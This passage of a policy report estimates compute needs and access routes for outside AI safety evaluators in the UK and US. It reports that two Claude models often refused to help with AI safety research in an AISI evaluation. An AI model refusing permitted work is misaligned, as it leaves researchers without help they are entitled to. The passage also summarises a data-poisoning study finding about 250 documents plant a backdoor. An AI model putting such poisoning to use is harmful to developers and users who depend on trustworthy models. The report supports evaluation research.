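Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI, and the benefit lasted through later training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. After that training, when both models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The effect of the bad examples did not last, and the model trained on them ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. The test is narrow because it only has models choose between two written answers, which is much easier to measure than what a model does over a long task.

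Each training run took about 20,000 H100-hours. The 6 FLOP rule gives 12,600, so the chips ran at about 32% utilisation. The ordinary model started from an existing one, so the three other models in the table took about 60,000 H100-hours in total. A group with less time could do similar work, because adding the good examples only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit. A tenth of a run would take about 2,000 H100-hours, well within a Gateway award.

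The second study, by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, concerned data poisoning. An attacker who can publish text online might plant documents that give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to create a backdoor across a wide range of sizes. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models harder to poison.

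The next table compares the largest models in the two studies with Kimi K2. The H100-hours are estimates from the 6 FLOP rule at 50% utilisation.

| Model | Total parameters | Training tokens | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geodesic Research's models | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 12,600 |
| Largest model in the poisoning study | 13 billion | 260 billion | 11,300 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 1.65 million |

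Kimi K2 has 77 times as many parameters as the larger of the two models and took at least 130 times as much compute to train. The poisoning result is more likely than Tice and colleagues' result to hold at frontier scale, because it held across a 22-fold range of model sizes, while their main comparison used only one size. But nobody has shown that the poisoning result holds for a model with a trillion parameters.

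Some other users have had much more time. A University College London project that builds models for British languages has used more than half a million chip-hours, and Prima Mente, a company that studies dementia, has access to a million. The University of Bristol reports using the machine to train a 100-billion-parameter model on 80 trillion tokens. By the 6 FLOP rule, that would take about 27 million H100-hours if every parameter were active, so the model must use only a small fraction of its parameters for each token or have trained on much less data.

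### Closed models and security

A public supercomputer offers little help in testing closed models as long as developers keep the weights. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5 and three Claude models would sabotage AI safety research. It found no confirmed case of sabotage, though two of the Claude models often refused to help with the research. The study relied on simulated conversations and on the access the developers gave, which included the full reasoning of the Claude models but not of GPT-5. It mentions no work on Isambard-AI.

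If developers agreed to hand over weights, Isambard-AI could in principle serve as the neutral site described earlier. It has ample memory, and the university already lets projects process sensitive patient data there. But protecting the weights of a leading model is harder on a machine with thousands of users. McIntosh-Smith said that flaws an attacker could use to break into a supercomputer were once very rare but are now found almost every week because people use AI to search for them. A separate machine for AISI would be easier to defend.

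### Zenith and the planned expansion

Isambard-AI has not grown since it opened, and still had about 5,448 chips in April 2026, according to Narayan's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a junior minister's answer to a parliamentary question. The main addition so far is Zenith, at the University of Cambridge, which replaced an older machine called Dawn in the Gateway route in October 2026. insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026) reported that the government spent £36 million on increasing the Cambridge centre's computing power sixfold.

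Zenith's main attraction for evaluators is its memory. The University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* lists eight AMD chips per server with 288 gibibytes each, or about 2.5 terabytes in total. A single server can therefore hold the open reference model even at 16 bits, or Kimi K3 as Moonshot AI distributes it. A Gateway award would run one server for 52 days. Programs written in PyTorch, the standard software for training models, usually run on these chips unchanged, but code that relies on NVIDIA's own tools would need adapting. On Zenith, a common PyTorch tool for starting training jobs works only within a single server.

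The government plans to spend over £1 billion to raise AIRR's capacity from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS" by 2030. If it counts speed the way the University of Bristol does, the target is equivalent to about 106,000 H100s. But DSIT defines the unit only as calculations per second, without specifying how many bits each number has. Newer chips are even faster at 4 bits, so the programme could reach the target with a much smaller gain in the 16-bit speed that matters for training.

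The largest new machine will cost £750 million. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), which invited organisations to host it, schedules the first phase for early 2028 and the full service for the 2029–30 financial year. The budget includes £400 million for specialised chips that run finished models. These chips would suit large experiments if someone adapts the software for trillion-parameter models. Fine-tuning models and training sparse dictionaries would depend on the more conventional part of the machine, whose £350 million budget also has to cover the building.

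Other additions could help sooner. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing plans a service that runs a range of models for users, so evaluators who need only a model's answers would not have to load it themselves. A national supercomputer in Edinburgh, due in 2027 and costing up to £750 million, will handle both scientific simulation and AI. AIRR is also testing cloud computing. The UK government's *Cloud access call* (2026) offered about 20 small and medium-sized companies up to £400,000 of cloud time each, with help from software engineers if needed. Assuming $1.30 to the pound and $2 per chip-hour, £400,000 would buy about 260,000 H100-hours. Applications were open for only a week in July.

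UK evaluators can also seek computing time from the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the European partnership that buys and runs shared supercomputers. The UK is a member, and DSIT says British researchers and businesses already have access to some of the partnership's largest machines and to its "AI factories", centres that offer computing time and support for AI projects. The roadmap gives no award sizes, so an evaluator should check the terms of a current EuroHPC call before planning a project around it.

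## How long each job would take on each machine

Dividing a job's H100-hours by the number of chips gives the time it would take, provided the chips have enough memory. The tables below do this for four amounts of hardware:

- Eight H100s make up one ordinary server.
- Ninety-six H100s make up twelve servers, the size at which Empire AI began.
- An award of 10,000 chip-hours is the most that a UK Gateway project or a medium project on Stanford's cluster can get.
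- All 5,448 chips of Isambard-AI, each about as fast as an H100, serve as an upper limit, since no project gets the whole machine.

Public awards vary so much that treating 10,000 chip-hours as typical is a judgement. According to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*, Nobel laureate David Baker's group received 5,000 hours on Lonestar, a machine in Texas. If those are chip-hours on its A100s, they equal about 1,600 H100-hours. The UK's largest awards are 1.4 million chip-hours, 140 times the size of a Gateway award.

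A Gateway award spread evenly over the three months that UKRI allows would run fewer than five chips at a time, too few to load the open reference model. The first table therefore assumes that the evaluator uses the award's hours in bursts, on 16 chips at a time.

### The open reference model

| Job | H100-hours | 8 H100s | 96 H100s | Award of 10,000 chip-hours | All of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
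| Supervised fine-tuning, 100 million tokens | 11 | 1.4 hours† | 7 minutes | 41 minutes | seconds |
| Reinforcement learning, 1,000 steps | 1,500 | 8 days† | 5 days‡ | 5 days‡ | 5 days‡ |
| The same, ten times less efficient | 15,000 | 78 days† | 6.5 days | 1.5 awards | 5 days‡ |
| Million-feature dictionary for one layer, including recording | 1,370 | 7 days† | 14 hours | 3.6 days | 15 minutes |
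| Cross-layer transcoder, 30 million features | 360,000 | 5.1 years† | 5 months† | 36 awards† | 2.8 days |
| Cross-layer transcoder, 1 billion features | 12 million | 170 years† | 14 years† | 1,200 awards† | 3 months† |

† The job doesn't fit in the chips' memory, so the figure covers only the time for the arithmetic.
‡ The time depends on how fast the model writes, regardless of the number of chips.

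The transcoder with 30 million features shows how the table works. On all of Isambard-AI it would take

360,000 ÷ 5,448 ≈ 66 hours,

or just under three days. On eight chips it would take 360,000 ÷ 8 = 45,000 hours, or a little over five years. But that second figure describes a run that could never start, because training the transcoder takes 108 terabytes of memory and eight H100s have 0.64. Even 96 chips, with 7.7 terabytes, could not hold the transcoder's parameters at 16 bits each, which take up 13.6.

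The transcoder fits on 282 of Isambard-AI's nodes, or 1,128 chips, and would finish in 13 days. The obstacle is getting that many chips at once. The largest UK award contains nearly four times the chip-hours the job needs, but spread over 12 months it averages only 160 chips. The UK government also sets usage quotas over each project's life to keep access fair and predictable, but it gives no figures for them. If the quotas hold a project near its average, the evaluator could never get 1,128 chips at once.

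The 28 petabytes of training data would exceed all the storage the University of Bristol lists for the machine, so the team would have to compute activations during training and discard them. This would add less than 1% to the job.

Isambard-AI could not run the billion-feature transcoder job in any amount of time, because the job would need about 3.6 petabytes of memory. The machine has 0.5 petabytes of fast memory, or about 1.2 petabytes including slower memory.

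The entries in the eight-chip column depend on the type of chip. A group with eight B200s, which can hold the model at 8 bits, could do the first four jobs, though reinforcement learning would be a tight fit. A group with eight H100s can still train the one-layer dictionary in about four days if someone else has recorded the activations, because the training needs only four chips.

A calculation that counts only arithmetic operations would miss most of these limits. In 2024, CSET estimated that all the machines then in the NAIRR pilot, working together, could train GPT-4 in 64 days. CSET assumed that the machines had enough memory and ran at full speed, but warned that hardware almost never runs at full speed.

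### The larger hypothetical model

The larger model needs at least 63 H100s to load at 8 bits. The next table therefore assumes that the evaluator runs 64 of Isambard-AI's chips at a time, which uses up the award in six and a half days.

| Job | H100-hours | 8 H100s | 96 H100s | Award of 10,000 chip-hours | All of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 100 | 13 hours† | 1 hour | 1.6 hours | 1 minute |
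| Reinforcement learning | 14,000 | 73 days† | 6 days | 1.4 awards | 5 days‡ |
| Million-feature dictionary for one layer, including recording | 7,200 | 37 days† | 3 days | 4.7 days | 1.3 hours |
| Cross-layer transcoder, 30 million features | 1.3 million | 19 years† | 1.5 years† | 130 awards† | 10 days |

The five-day estimate for reinforcement learning assumes that the larger model also writes 50 tokens per second, but a model with nine times as many active parameters may well be slower. The transcoder would take up about 400 terabytes during training, three-quarters of Isambard-AI's fast memory. All these estimates also assume that a developer would hand over the weights.

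### Why dictionaries grow more slowly than models

Fine-tuning the larger model takes more than nine times as much compute as fine-tuning the open reference model, because it has more than nine times as many active parameters. Training the one-layer dictionary takes only 2.3 times as much compute for the larger model as for the reference model, and training the transcoder takes 3.7 times as much.

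This is because a dictionary takes only the model's activations as input, not its parameters. For a given number of features, the compute it needs grows with the model's width and, in a cross-layer transcoder, with the number of layers. The number of experts in each layer doesn't affect the dictionary's size.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 times as many parameters as Kimi K2 but the same width, so training a million-feature dictionary for one layer would take the same 800 H100-hours. A transcoder with 30 million features would take about 540,000 H100-hours instead of 360,000, because Kimi K3 has 93 layers instead of 61. Only the time to record activations depends on the number of active parameters. Recording them for 16 billion tokens would take about 1,850 H100-hours instead of 570.

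This comparison holds the number of features fixed, although larger models may need more, as Gao and colleagues found within the GPT-4 family. If the larger hypothetical model needed five times as many features as the open reference model, and training tokens grew with the number of features at the rate Gao and colleagues measured, training its transcoder would take about 19 million H100-hours instead of 1.3 million.

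### How many runs a result takes

The tables cover one successful run. Researchers usually need several runs to find settings that work, recover from mistakes and check that a result holds up. The best evidence on the total compute they need comes from AI developers. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on R&D computing with what the final training runs of their released models cost.

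| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Total per dollar spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

The two Chinese companies disclosed their spending when they went public. The OpenAI figure is less certain because Epoch AI, which published Denain and Wu's analysis, took it from press reports about documents shown to investors in September 2024. Those documents included projections for the rest of the year. Epoch AI also had to guess how OpenAI spread some of its research spending over several years. For all three companies, the cost of the final runs is an estimate. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million.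 Without that model's training cost, the share falls to about 12%.

An evaluator's ratio could be lower because the developers' totals include basic research, artificial training data and unreleased models, none of which an outside evaluator has to produce. Following a published method also avoids many failed experiments. Denain and Wu looked for this effect among the companies, expecting those behind the frontier to devote a larger share to final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. On the other hand, an outside team working on a trillion-parameter model for the first time will probably waste more runs than a developer's engineers.

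A factor of 4 to 10 is a reasonable planning range for work that is new to a team. For the open reference model, it gives these project totals:

- Reinforcement learning would take 6,000 to 15,000 H100-hours.
- A one-layer dictionary would take 5,500 to 14,000.
- The 30-million-feature transcoder would take 1.4 to 3.6 million, or 11 to 28 days of all of Isambard-AI.

The first two projects might still fit in a Gateway award. UKRI lets a project that has used over 90% of its hours request one top-up of 50%, which raises the maximum to 15,000 hours. The transcoder project would use up the largest UK award even at its lowest estimate, and would exceed it at any higher one.

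Teams can keep the factor down for transcoders by experimenting on small ones. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku with 300,000 to 30 million features in total. On the open reference model, a trial with 3 million features would take about 8,000 H100-hours, or 2% of the full-size run, so 20 trials would use less than half as much compute as that run. But settings found on small transcoders don't always work on larger ones. As the Haiku transcoders grew, the researchers had to raise the penalty for active features to keep more of them from becoming active on each token. A team will therefore probably have to repeat at least part of the full-size run.

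### Which assumptions change the answer

Supervised fine-tuning takes little compute under almost any assumptions. Even at 15% utilisation, with ten times as many examples and 20 training attempts, it would take about 7,000 H100-hours, less than one Gateway award.

The estimates for the other jobs are less certain. The next table shows the smallest UK award with enough hours for one run on the open reference model when one assumption is changed at a time. AI Open Access, the route for the largest awards, is closed, so a job that needs it may currently have no route.

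| Job | Change | H100-hours | Smallest award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (1,500) | 20% utilisation | 3,800 | Gateway |
| | 5% utilisation | 15,000 | Gateway with top-up |
| | 1% utilisation | 75,000 | AI Open Access |
| | attempts twice as long | 3,000 | Gateway |
| One-layer dictionary (1,370) | recording at the speed Goodfire measured | 3,300 | Gateway |
| | 10 million features, 72 billion tokens | 38,000 | AI Open Access |
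| Cross-layer transcoder (360,000) | half as many tokens | 180,000 | AI Open Access |
| | faster training steps, as Zhuo and colleagues measured | 125,000 | AI Open Access |
| | sparse kernels with the full theoretical saving | 12,000 | Gateway with top-up |
| | seven times slower than the formula, as in Draye and colleagues' run | 2.5 million | none |
| | 3 million features, 3.6 billion tokens | 8,000 | Gateway |
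| | 300 million features, 72 billion tokens | 16 million | none |

For reinforcement learning, utilisation matters most. Denain and Wu assumed 5–20% in the main text of their article but 1–10% in its appendix, and the table shows that the difference could decide whether a small award is enough. Combining the lowest utilisation with the highest ratio of experiments to final runs would count some idle time twice, because the ratio is based on spending and so already includes the time developers' chips sit idle during experiments.

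Doubling the length of the attempts raises the minimum duration from about five days to nine, but the hours needed still fit in a Gateway award.

The larger one-layer dictionary needs more than twice the compute that Gateway can provide, and a Rapid Access award covers only about half of what it needs. But the job is too small for AI Open Access, which has a minimum of 50,000 chip-hours. It would also have been too small for the route UKRI ran for 50,000 to 150,000 chip-hours, which had a budget of 2 million hours.

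The transcoder is the only job that could fit in either a small award or none, depending on the assumptions, and its memory needs matter as well as its hours. Sparse kernels and shorter training reduce the arithmetic, but the evaluator would still need 1,128 chips at once. Using fewer features reduces both arithmetic and memory. A transcoder with 3 million features would fit on 29 of Isambard-AI's nodes and finish in about three days. If it ran as slowly as the published runs, which took 5 to 15 times the calculated hours, it would need 40,000 to 120,000 H100-hours and no longer fit in a Gateway award.

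A transcoder this small might also be too crude to be useful. Ameisen and colleagues tested how well a small 18-layer model still worked when features replaced all its feed-forward blocks. Their largest transcoder for that model had 10 million features, or about 590,000 per layer. With it, the model predicted the same next word as the original on half of the test prompts, which were ones the original got right without being very confident. In the open reference model, which is far more capable, 3 million features spread over 61 layers come to about 49,000 per layer.

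### Waiting for chips and testing before release

Evaluators who test a closed model before its release also have a deadline. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a post by miclchen, lists how long outside testers had, quoting developers' and evaluators' reports. An AI model did most of the research, and miclchen spot-checked the results. The post covers only cases with published durations, so it may not be representative. The table compares some of these cases with the official time limits and the waits for public machines.

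| | Length |
|---|---|
| **Time for testing** | |
| AISI, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3 working days |
| METR, GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 7 days |
| SecureBio, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 8 days |
| METR, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 2 weeks |
| METR, GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 weeks |
| Minimum in the EU Code for most evaluations | 20 business days |
| US government, under an order of June 2026 | up to 30 days |
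| **Wait for machine time** | |
| NAIRR start-up project, review only | up to 2 weeks |
| Gateway, from application to access | about 1 month |
| AI Open Access, from deadline to earliest start | 38 days |
| NAIRR research project | up to 3 months, plus 1–3 weeks of setup |

The 30 days come from Executive Order 14409. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the order asks participating developers to give the government their most capable models before the first release to trusted partners. The order is voluntary, concerns models' hacking ability and gives no access to university groups or nonprofits.

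Testers may also get no time at all. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, September 2026) reported that AISI would not receive the two companies' new models for testing. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

Someone who applies for a Gateway award on the day their access to a closed model begins would typically get the chips after the test had ended, even if it lasted four weeks. On Michael and colleagues' timetable, a NAIRR research award could arrive more than two months after that. NAIRR's *Frequently Asked Questions* once gave a shorter typical time, with decisions by the end of the month after the application, which is still a wait of at least six weeks. Only a start-up project could plausibly begin within those four weeks.

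These delays affect all the supporting work, such as rehearsing the tests on an open-weight model, running a second model to grade the answers, or analysing thousands of transcripts. An evaluator can rent chips for this at short notice. The delays don't affect work on the closed model itself, which has to run on the developer's machines.

The alternative is for the team to hold an award before the model arrives. This is difficult with Gateway, because UKRI makes the hours available as soon as it approves a project and doesn't then let applicants postpone the start. The hours expire after three months, and because of the lottery, a team can't count on an unbroken series of awards. NAIRR research projects suit this better because they can last 12 months. The team must have work ready at the start, but it could begin with an open-weight model and save some hours for later.

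If the chips are already in place, supervised fine-tuning fits even in a window of three working days. Reinforcement learning takes about five days at best, so it would not fit in AISI's window for Claude Opus 4.6 and could be run only once in METR's for GPT-4.5. The one-layer dictionary for a model of the larger size would take a similar time on 64 chips. The transcoder would take ten days on a machine as large as all of Isambard-AI, so it would fit in two weeks only if the first attempt succeeded.

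Developers also keep changing the model during the window. Apollo Research received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another on 26 January, ten days before the release. A dictionary started on the first version would still have been in training when the second arrived, and the team would have had to check whether it fitted the new version. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment of the model because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop.
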